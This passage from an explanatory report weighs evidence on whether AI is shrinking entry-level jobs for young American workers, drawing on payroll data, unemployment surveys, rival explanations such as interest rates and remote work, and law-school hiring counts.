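| Jobs held by people aged 22–25 | Share in November 2022 | Change to June 2026 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 57% | −11% | −6.3 points |
| Less exposed | 43% | +10% | +4.3 points |
| All | 100% | | −2.0 points |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at −1.9%, and rounding accounts for the difference.

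A large gap among young workers barely shows in national employment because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a very similar ADP sample in November 2022. If 57% of them were in exposed jobs, that group made up about 4% of all workers, and losing 11% of it would cut total employment by less than half a percent.

Experienced workers have no comparable gap. At ages 35 to 49, employment in exposed jobs grew by about 10%. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed groups of occupations, the most exposed fell behind by 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25. They also fell behind by about 5 points at ages 26 to 30, but that difference could be due to chance. There was no clear difference at any older age.

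The pattern among young workers also varies by occupation. About 30% of the most exposed occupations employed more young people in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60% of the least exposed.

### What a kept-pace gap measures

The gap is a comparison of two growth rates, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had held steady, the gap would have been 11%.

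Young people who take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one also count twice when the two groups are compared. If each group has 100 young workers and five who would have become bookkeepers become nurses, the groups become 95 and 105, a gap of nearly 10% even though no one is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no meaningful change in how often workers move between more and less exposed occupations, but that finding doesn't cover people who choose a different first job.

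Switching can't explain all of the decline, though. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2% while employment across the sample grew by 6%, leaving it nearly 8% lower than if it had kept pace. Some young people were studying, working for firms outside the sample or out of work, and the payroll records can't distinguish between these.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16% in the November 2025 version, and the latest figure is 19%. The first two figures were calculated differently from the latest one, so the three can't be read as a trend.

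The earlier figures come from comparing young people in different jobs at the same firm. This controls for anything that affects a firm's whole young workforce in a given month, such as losing a big client. The 19% figure pools all the firms without this adjustment.

The two methods can give very different results. In an invented example, a software company employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 10 in less exposed ones, and it cuts both groups by a fifth. A building company employs 10 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and it expands both groups by a tenth. Neither firm has changed its mix of young staff, so the comparison inside firms gives a gap of zero. Across both firms, however, exposed jobs fell from 110 to 91 while less exposed jobs rose from 110 to 118, which gives a kept-pace gap of 23%.

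Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched to the kept-pace gap because it requires no modelling choices. They also calculated it for the data ending in July 2025 and got 15%, so on the same measure the gap grew to 19% in eleven months.

The older method now gives a smaller figure than it did at first. Since August 2025 the researchers have improved how they match job titles to occupations and started filling in missing titles. When they applied the August 2025 rules to the new data, young workers in the most exposed occupations were only about 5% behind those in the least exposed, a difference that could easily be chance. The shortfall in the second most exposed group was about 12%, much as before. (They now put the August 2025 estimate for the most exposed group at 11.7 log points, a fall of about 11% rather than the headline 13%.) Looser rules that let in smaller firms give shortfalls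 of about 7% and 11% for the two groups, both unlikely to be chance. There is still a gap inside firms, but it is smaller than 19% and more sensitive to how the researchers handle the data.

### Readings since June 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public website that Brynjolfsson's group runs with ADP, updates the main results every month. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reported there that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year before. It had been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment fell 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and grew 1.8% in the least exposed jobs.

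These changes cover one year, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%, which covers more than three and a half years. They are reasonably consistent with it, though, because a gap that grows by four points in eleven months implies that exposed jobs are falling behind by a few percent a year.

Young people's employment in the least exposed jobs was flat over the year to July, after growing earlier. If that continues, the employment gap between the most and least exposed jobs could widen more slowly even while young people's prospects get worse, because their employment in the least exposed jobs is no longer growing. Young women's employment is already falling in both groups, by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and 3.6% in the least exposed over the latest year that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab covers. Young men's employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed occupations and rose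 by 1.1% in the least exposed. Women are also more likely than men to work in exposed jobs.

The Lab last updated the dashboard on 21 October 2026. According to its summary, the declines in exposed early-career jobs "not only persist, but deepen", with weaker signs of the same pattern up to age 34. Employment has fallen substantially among software developers and customer service representatives aged 22 to 25, but has grown among home health aides of the same age.

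In their summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" and say they don't know whether the gap will grow, settle or reverse. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates, but it shrinks when they allow for education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is much smaller in national surveys. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg (2026) in the Fortune article *‘It’s not going away’*. Lichtenberg also wrote that the technology is eliminating the "on-ramp" to careers, which the researchers don't claim.

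### Fewer hires, no extra departures

Employment in a group can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire whenever a worker appears on a firm's payroll for the first time, and a separation whenever a worker leaves the payroll for any reason. They divide a year's total of each by the number of people in the group at the start of that year.

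Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure, so dismissals can't explain the gap in employment. Hiring, however, fell more in the exposed jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found much the same at firms that adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite some contrary evidence, a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

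The number of workers in an age group can fall quickly through lower hiring alone, because people keep growing out of the group. Roughly a quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds turn 26 each year, so about nine in ten of those in the group in November 2022 had left it by June 2026. The workers counted after the 11% fall are therefore mostly different people from those who held the jobs when ChatGPT came out. Someone who became a junior accountant in 2022 has probably kept the job or moved to another, and the shortfall has affected people who left education later.

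The measure is also sensitive to any general hiring slowdown. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and nearly all the young people in them are recent hires. In less exposed jobs, workers hired at 19 can grow into the age group even when hiring slows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could make exposed jobs look worse, but reply that hiring fell by more than this effect would imply, and that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

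### Jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to sort occupations by how people use AI. Anthropic counts a use as automation when someone hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until the result works. Augmentation, or assisted use, includes asking the model to explain a subject or check finished work.

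The researchers then related each occupation's employment change to its share of automated use, its share of assisted use and its total use of Claude, considered together. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automated share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average share and one well above average). The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 50. Assisted use had no clear relation to young people's employment, but was associated with about 2 points more growth at ages 41 to 49. Records from September 2025 to April 2026 gave similar results.

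Young workers lost ground specifically in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs, since few other explanations predict that pattern. Accountants and auditors, along with receptionists, are among the occupations with the most automated use of AI.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Some of the jobs with the most assisted use, such as chief executive, are open to few 22-year-olds. The measure is also a share of conversations, so a job can rank high on assistance even if hardly anyone in it uses Claude, as maintenance work does in the first set of records. Cause could also run the other way. If a firm stops hiring juniors for reasons unrelated to AI, its remaining seniors may hand the routine work to a chatbot, which would raise the occupation's share of automated use.

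Comparing places gives a rougher test. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. The fall was about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. States that use Claude heavily may also have more of the technology firms that overhired during the pandemic, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of that overhiring.

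### Little change in base pay

If employers wanted fewer young people in exposed jobs, economists would expect pay to fall as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in the growth of base pay by age or exposure. But a firm that stops recruiting is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, which can raise its average pay, so they looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new recruits. Stayers' pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure.

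This is hard to reconcile with Azar and colleagues' finding that starting pay for juniors fell by about 6% at exposed firms. However, they compared firms and relied partly on estimated salaries, while ADP records what employers pay.

Employers may be slow to change starting salaries, or AI may be pushing pay both up and down. Taking over simple tasks can leave a job that is harder and better paid, while taking over expert tasks makes the expertise less valuable. The data also cover only base pay. They leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up much of what people earn in finance and technology, so they would not show a cut in bank analysts' bonuses.

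### The test of codified and tacit knowledge

The 2026 revision adds a test of the idea that AI replaces what people learn from courses and helps those who have learned from practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and again for tacit knowledge. They gave the model examples to learn from: accounting, law and programming as codified, and negotiation, coaching and customer service as tacit. They then averaged the scores for each occupation and split occupations into those above and below the mean on each scale. (The body of the paper describes an index that relies on required education and work experience instead, but the chart of results uses the model's scores.)

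The results match the theory's predictions. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

The first result, which is the relevant one for graduates, is the weaker of the two. It is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, whereas the result for experienced workers remains significant. The test doesn't use any measure of AI, and universities mostly teach codified knowledge, so it can't distinguish AI replacing that knowledge from a wider problem in graduate jobs.

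The test also compares occupations, while the theory is mainly about people within an occupation. A trainee and a partner get the same rating, as they do in the exposure scores.

### How much of this is about graduates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues define young workers by age, so the group includes people who never went to university. Several of the largest exposed occupations, such as customer service, reception and general office work, are open to people without a degree. The 19% is therefore not a figure for graduates, or for the smaller group heading into the professional elite.

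In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. In occupations where more than 70% have one, it fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. So young people in graduate occupations do seem to be struggling, but not clearly more so where AI can do more of the work. One reason may be that nearly all graduate jobs are fairly exposed. No mainly graduate occupation is in the least exposed group, which leaves little to compare the more exposed ones with.

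The age limits leave out some future members of the elite. An American lawyer usually spends four years on a first degree and three at law school, so rarely practises before 25. Doctors take longer. Most junior lawyers would therefore appear in the 26-to-30 group. In the band of occupations that includes law, employment at those ages fell about 6 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed jobs, or 9 points in a larger sample of firms. But that band also includes graphic designers, hotel desk clerks and estate agents, and the payroll study gives no separate figure for lawyers.

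## Whether AI is the cause of weak graduate employment

Payroll records show that employers have slowed their hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI, but not why. At about the same time, the US central bank began raising interest rates (in March 2022), a pandemic hiring boom ended, remote work became normal, and graduates who had spent part of their education in lockdown began applying for jobs. Like AI, most of these changes probably affected office workers more than plumbers or dishwashers.

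### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If AI were shutting graduates out of work, their unemployment rate ought to rise as firms adopt it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this rise in data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June to August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect on graduates to show.

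Unemployment among recent college graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, against 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It hadn't risen significantly faster than among people of the same age without a degree or among graduates aged 30 to 49. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant difference by AI exposure.

The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu therefore added graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate did not increase significantly in 2026.

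These results are good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. The survey reaches few young people in any one occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got very noisy results when they tried to repeat their payroll analysis with it. The comparison also depends on the base year, because unemployment in 2026 was a percentage point higher than in 2022 but half a point lower than in 2024. The years between 2022 and 2026 may already include some effect of AI.

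A lower figure, 5.6%, appears more often in the news. It comes from the New York Fed (2026), one of the US central bank's regional banks, which gave it as the rate for recent graduates in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. The two figures come from the same survey but describe different people at different times of year, as the definitions in Poleg's *Graduate unemployment* help to show:

| | Fairlie and Wu | New York Fed |
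|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 22–27 |
| Highest degree | Bachelor's | Bachelor's or higher |
| People still studying | Excluded | Excluded |
| Period | June–August 2026 | March 2026 |
| Unemployment | 7.3% | 5.6% |

The season alone could explain most of the difference. If summer unemployment runs nearly two points above the rest of the year, a summer rate of 7.3% implies a rate of about 5.4% in the other nine months. The older graduates in the New York Fed's data have also had longer to find a job.

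The unemployment rate for recent graduates has barely moved lately. It was about 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 and 5.7% in the fourth, according to the New York Fed, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives 5.6% for the second quarter of 2026. Recent graduates also lost their advantage over other workers well before generative AI. Their unemployment rate has generally been higher than other workers' since late 2018, according to Will Raderman's guest post for the research group Employ America.

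### How exposed jobs can shrink while unemployment holds steady

The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are working or looking. Suppose that out of 100 young graduates, 60 have exposed jobs, 33 have other jobs and 7 are unemployed. Employers then cut the number of exposed jobs to 54. Of the six graduates who miss out, four take less exposed jobs and two go back to university and stop looking for work. Seven of the remaining 98 are unemployed, so the unemployment rate has risen from 7.0% to 7.1%, while exposed employment has fallen by a tenth.

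If many graduates were moving into worse jobs, underemployment (the share of graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree) should have climbed. The New York Fed put it at 42.5% at the end of 2025. It was 41.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 42% in the second. These figures are high, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes the rise over the past three years as slight. However, a graduate who becomes a nurse or a teacher instead of an analyst wouldn't add to underemployment, since those jobs also require degrees.

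People can also stop looking for work. Ozimek and Goldschlag (2026), in *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, criticise the debate for relying on the unemployment rate, which leaves out anyone who is neither working nor looking. According to Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, while the share of young graduates fell by only 0.8. When discouraged non-graduates stop looking, their unemployment rate falls, which makes graduates look worse by comparison than they are.

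The payroll study and the unemployment survey also cover different people, since the payroll group includes young workers who never went to university. Both findings can therefore be right. Together they suggest that AI, or whatever else is shrinking exposed junior jobs, has so far affected which jobs young people get more than whether they find work. That could still matter a great deal to someone hoping to join the professional elite.

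### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

AI can't have caused a decline in exposed jobs that began before employers had the technology. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked for the start of the decline in monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each broad occupational group in each state, they divided the number of claims by the number of people employed, which gives a rough probability that a worker in that group and state is claiming benefits.

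This risk is normally 20–80% lower in highly exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups with little exposure, such as construction. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk in the most exposed groups levelled off after the launch, when AI should have been pushing it up. Frank and colleagues considered whether earlier AI could be responsible, such as GitHub's Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022. But risk also rose among office staff, architects and lawyers, which a coding assistant can't explain.

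Benefit claims are a poor guide to graduate hiring, though. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim, and the payroll study found that young people's employment fell because firms hired less, not because they dismissed more. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth with its share of all newly started jobs. A class that takes 10% of all newly started jobs in a month but only 9% of the most exposed ones has a gap of −10%.

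The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost identical paths. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse at the same stage after graduation, and the shortfall opened before ChatGPT's release. They also fell behind in well-paid jobs, where the pattern was, if anything, clearer. After the release, the class of 2022 was significantly under-represented across the upper seven tenths of the salary range. This points to a general difficulty in getting good first jobs, which would partly show up as a shortfall in AI-exposed jobs because those jobs tend to pay more.

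A further analysis, using 3 million university syllabi, is less persuasive. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks AI can do had shorter job searches and, in highly exposed occupations, higher starting pay. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that such skills kept their value. But the effects are small, the syllabi stop in 2017, and students choose their courses. In the same data, the pay premium for an exposed first job shrank by about 70% after the launch, as one would expect if AI were replacing juniors.

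Studies differ on when the decline began. Using government hiring records, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, that hires of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately and lastingly after ChatGPT's release in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. Employment of young workers there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers reported that the relative decline became clear only in 2024 once they controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole. They said that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier fall.

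A decline in graduate employment that began in 2024 would fit the AI explanation better than one that began in late 2022, because the first chatbots couldn't do much of a trainee's work. AI could explain an earlier decline only if firms had stopped hiring in anticipation of better tools. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that counts against this idea. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans.

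### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

During the pandemic, office staff could work from home while restaurants and shops closed, so employers kept hiring for AI-exposed jobs while cutting others. Some of the later decline could simply be a return to normal after that hiring.

The payroll study measures this by comparing young people's employment in the most exposed occupations with their employment in the least exposed. Relative employment in the exposed jobs rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. By late 2022 it had fallen back to its 2018–2019 level, and it has since dropped about 17 points below that.

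Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were a boom unwinding, it would have stopped when employment returned to its 2018–2019 level. It kept going for more than three years, so they think a lasting change is more likely than a temporary one. This is reasonable, although employment in these jobs needn't naturally settle at its 2018–2019 level.

The speed of the fall fits the AI explanation less well, because the decline didn't speed up when generative AI arrived. The exposed jobs lost about 13 points in the roughly 29 months from mid-2020 to November 2022, or 0.45 a month. They then lost about 17 points in the 43 months to June 2026, or 0.4 a month. AI could have caused all of the later fall only if the earlier causes faded just as AI took over with about the same strength. That isn't impossible, since reopening restaurants and shops could explain the earlier fall.

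Technology firms had the biggest boom. Job adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. That same year, a tax change required US firms to spread the cost of domestic research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once. Frank and colleagues suggest the tax change as a possible cause of the fall, but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

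These explanations fit young programmers well but everyone else poorly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computing occupations from the payroll data, the estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds hardly changed, and removing technology firms reduced it only slightly.

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs is the predictable result of the sharpest rise in US interest rates in four decades. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and invest. Training a new graduate is also an investment, since the firm pays before it benefits, and leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing someone.

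Frank and colleagues provide the best statistical support for this view. In their claims data, the difference in unemployment risk between exposed and less exposed groups shrinks as the central bank's main rate rises. Once they account for this, the period after ChatGPT's launch explains almost nothing more. If they leave interest rates out, the launch appears to have had a large effect.

One weakness of this result is that there is only one national interest rate, and it rose steeply just as generative AI was spreading, so a model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Falling rates should make the two easier to tell apart. Rates have since levelled off and come down, yet the payroll gap has kept growing.

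Brynjolfsson and colleagues approach the question by asking which occupations suffer most when rates rise. Construction is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI, and across all occupations the two measures tend to move in opposite directions. They then estimated how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, holding other characteristics of the occupations constant:

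| Characteristics held constant | Most exposed relative to least exposed, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and ignores age. It might not detect a cut in graduate recruitment at a consulting firm whose clients had stopped spending. Interest rates probably explain part of the weakness in office hiring around 2022 and 2023, but they are a poor explanation for a gap that has widened since rates came down.

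### Remote work

New employees learn a lot from the people sitting near them. A firm whose staff work from home may decide that teaching a beginner is too much trouble and hire someone experienced instead.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) compares occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with others, such as mechanical engineering. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment in the remote-friendly occupations rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates and fell slightly among older ones. In the other occupations, young graduates' position relative to older ones worsened in 2020 but soon recovered. From these differences, the paper calculates that remote work could explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

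They also had data from a large American company, where people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback. The company hired fewer inexperienced people when its offices closed. After they reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except for teams spread over several locations. This is unusually direct evidence of how remote work can block juniors, though it comes from one firm.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the strongest claim against AI as the cause. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that a language model can help with, so a study that measures only AI exposure will attribute some of the effect of remote work to AI. Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts. The link between remote work and lower early-career hiring remained, while the link with AI shrank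 sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, but found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they allowed for remote work. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and identified juniors by a seniority score, while the payroll study used age. They also found the decline among young people in exposed jobs that can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk.

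Timing also counts against remote work as the main explanation for the recent decline. Remote work rose suddenly in 2020 and has stayed high since, which should have caused one large drop in junior hiring but wouldn't obviously cause a gap that was still widening in 2026. Even so, there is good evidence that remote work matters. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work in the occupation, though not to AI exposure.

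The two causes may also reinforce each other, because firms that took up remote work seem to have been quicker to adopt AI. According to the University of Warwick's summary of Lambert and Schindler's research, researchers need detailed data on AI adoption to separate the two causes. Remote work would be the easier problem to solve, according to the summary, because employers could redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring.

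### Weaker schooling, or AI acting through education

The payroll gap shrinks most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts it from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

One interpretation is that the pandemic's disruption of schools and universities is a confounder. Employers may find recent graduates less well prepared and hire fewer of them, and because most graduate jobs are exposed to AI, this would look like an AI effect. The age pattern is consistent with this interpretation, since people who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 were roughly 16 to 19 when schools closed, while those who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had mostly finished school by then.

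The other interpretation is that AI reduces the number of jobs that require a degree by replacing the codified knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for degrees removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure, much as a study of smoking would underestimate its harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. The larger is correct if a high share of graduates mainly reflects exposure to AI, and the smaller if it reflects separate problems in the graduate job market. The range is wider than that, because the estimate with all the controls has a margin of error from about −19 points to +3, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the original estimate.

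Weaker schooling is unlikely to explain the whole payroll gap, because the gap also appears in occupations where few workers have a degree, and there it extends to workers up to age 30. Young people's employment in jobs less exposed to AI also grew by about 10% overall, even though those employers were recruiting from the same disrupted generation. Neither finding is decisive, since office employers may care more than construction firms about what someone learned at school.

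### More graduates and fewer openings

Universities may also be producing graduates faster than the economy produces graduate jobs. Researchers at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, quoted in NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds*, attributed graduate unemployment mainly to a lasting shift in technology hiring as the number of job seekers grew strongly.

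A larger supply of graduates could explain why more of them are unemployed, but it can't easily explain why fewer young people work in exposed jobs. If supply were the only change, pay would fall and employers would probably hire more graduates. In the payroll records, employment falls while base pay hardly changes, which looks more like a drop in demand.

Low hiring across the economy explains weak graduate employment better than AI does. Since 2022 American firms have hired and dismissed few people, a pattern economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. When experienced staff stay put, there are fewer vacancies, which hurts people without jobs most. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) notes that hiring for teenagers' summer jobs also slowed in 2025, although AI hardly affects that work. EPI finds that unemployment has risen among young people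 both with and without degrees, which is hard to blame on a technology that mainly does office work.

Young people are also struggling in other countries. *The Capability Transfer* reports that unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds in the euro area was 15.1% in early 2026, 0.6 points above its 2023 average. It quotes the European Central Bank's view that there isn't yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern specifically to generative AI or remote work.

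Low hiring explains why young workers as a group have fallen behind older ones. It explains less well why they have done so much worse in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, because hiring fell further in the exposed jobs. Graduates start work later, which makes exposed jobs more sensitive to a hiring freeze, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this accounts for only part of the difference.

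### Why a national survey shows a much smaller gap

If AI had cut young people's employment nationwide by as much as it fell in the payroll data, the drop should also appear in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by 2.2 points in the survey, a gap that could be due to chance.

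Most of the disagreement between the national survey and the payroll data comes from education, health and public administration. In these sectors, young people's employment grew about 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed according to the survey, but about 7 points slower according to the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, with a gap of about 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data.

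Some of the difference may come from the weights the Census Bureau uses to scale its sample up to the whole population, which changed in 2024 when the bureau revised how it estimates immigration. Without weights, the national gap is 4.7 points, still far below the payroll figure. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the payroll sample, which includes few small or new firms.

The 19% kept-pace gap is therefore an unreliable estimate for the whole country, but there is a large gap in the industries that lead to many elite careers. Because the data sources agree on those industries, the decline is unlikely to be a quirk of one payroll company's clients. Their agreement doesn't help identify the cause, because professional and financial firms also had the most remote work.

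### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

The figure could be too high because firms have reasons to blame AI. Frank and colleagues discuss "AI washing", in which managers cite AI when they are really cutting costs, correcting overhiring or responding to poor results. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

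The figure could also be too low, and for junior jobs this is probably the bigger problem. A firm that takes on 30 trainees instead of 50 has no layoffs to announce. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen because firms are hiring less, so a count of layoffs would largely miss the fall even if AI were entirely responsible. The count also doesn't separate first-year analysts from experienced managers, so it is weak evidence on whether AI is blocking graduates.

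### How far the data lag behind the technology

Most of the evidence against AI as the main cause dates from an earlier generation of the technology. Frank and colleagues' LinkedIn data end in December 2024 and their benefit-claims data in October 2025. The American Community Survey comparison and the calculation that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment both stop in 2024. These studies can show that something other than AI hurt graduates in 2022, but they can't rule out that AI is hurting them now.

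AI has improved quickly since then. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace held, models in December 2026 could handle tasks about 25 times as long as in October 2025, when their claims data end, and four times as long as in June 2026, when the main payroll data end.

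Recruitment adds a further delay, because many students apply long before they graduate. Irene Chang, an industrial engineering graduate interviewed in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), started applying about a year earlier, while she was still at university. She had sent around 450 applications and done 19 interviews without getting an offer. Some of the employers that turned her down probably settled their 2026 plans in autumn 2025, before they could have tried the newest agents.

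Improvements in AI had not visibly accelerated the decline by mid-2026. On the kept-pace measure, the gap in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs grew by almost half a percentage point a month up to July 2025, when it reached 15%. Over the next eleven months it grew by just over a third of a point a month, to 19%.

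## Entry-level hiring in law, consulting, accounting, finance and software

The payroll study puts junior lawyers in the same band as hotel desk clerks, so it can't show how many people are starting partnership-track jobs. Counts by professional bodies and recruiters come closer to measuring this. News stories often confuse three figures: how many graduates an employer plans to hire, how many it hires, and how many jobs it says AI has replaced. A bank can announce a smaller analyst class and then exceed its target because more people than usual accept its offers. It can also hire fewer people without announcing it, or blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway.

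### Where new American lawyers found jobs

American law has unusually good records of entry-level hiring. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), a body for people who recruit and advise new lawyers, tracks what each law school class is doing ten months after graduation. Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* that 32,619 members of that class had jobs in March 2026, 7.7% fewer than in the class before. The approximate figures below are calculated from their percentages.

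| Employer | Jobs, class of 2025 | Change from class of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 19,869 | −941 |
| Government | about 3,910 | about −670 |
| Judges (clerkships) | 3,253 | about −290 |
| Public interest bodies | 2,945 | about −475 |
| Business | 2,180 | about −290 |
| Education | 445 | −39 |
| All | 32,619 | −2,716 |

Government, clerkships and public interest work employed under a third of the class but accounted for more than half of the fall. Much of the drop in these jobs was political. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring, and agencies withdrew offers that students had already accepted. Because of the freeze, the federal Honors Programs, a competitive entry route into government for young lawyers, took 50 graduates instead of 317.

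The total number of jobs held by new law graduates is a poor measure of how many lawyers employers want, because it leaves out unfilled vacancies. The class of 2025 was 7.0% smaller than the class of 2024. When more than nine in ten graduates find work, a class that is 7% smaller will fill roughly 7% fewer jobs, however many vacancies there are. If the employment rate had stayed at 93.4% instead of falling to 92.8%, only about 200 more graduates would have been employed.

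Gray and Taylor think instead that the market shrank and the class was lucky to be small. The withdrawn federal offers support this view, since those were real vacancies that disappeared. But a steep fall in demand usually pushes graduates into worse jobs, and this class did well. A record 84.6% took jobs that require a law licence, and only 6.7% of those in work were looking for a different job, the lowest share NALP has recorded.

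### The largest law firms

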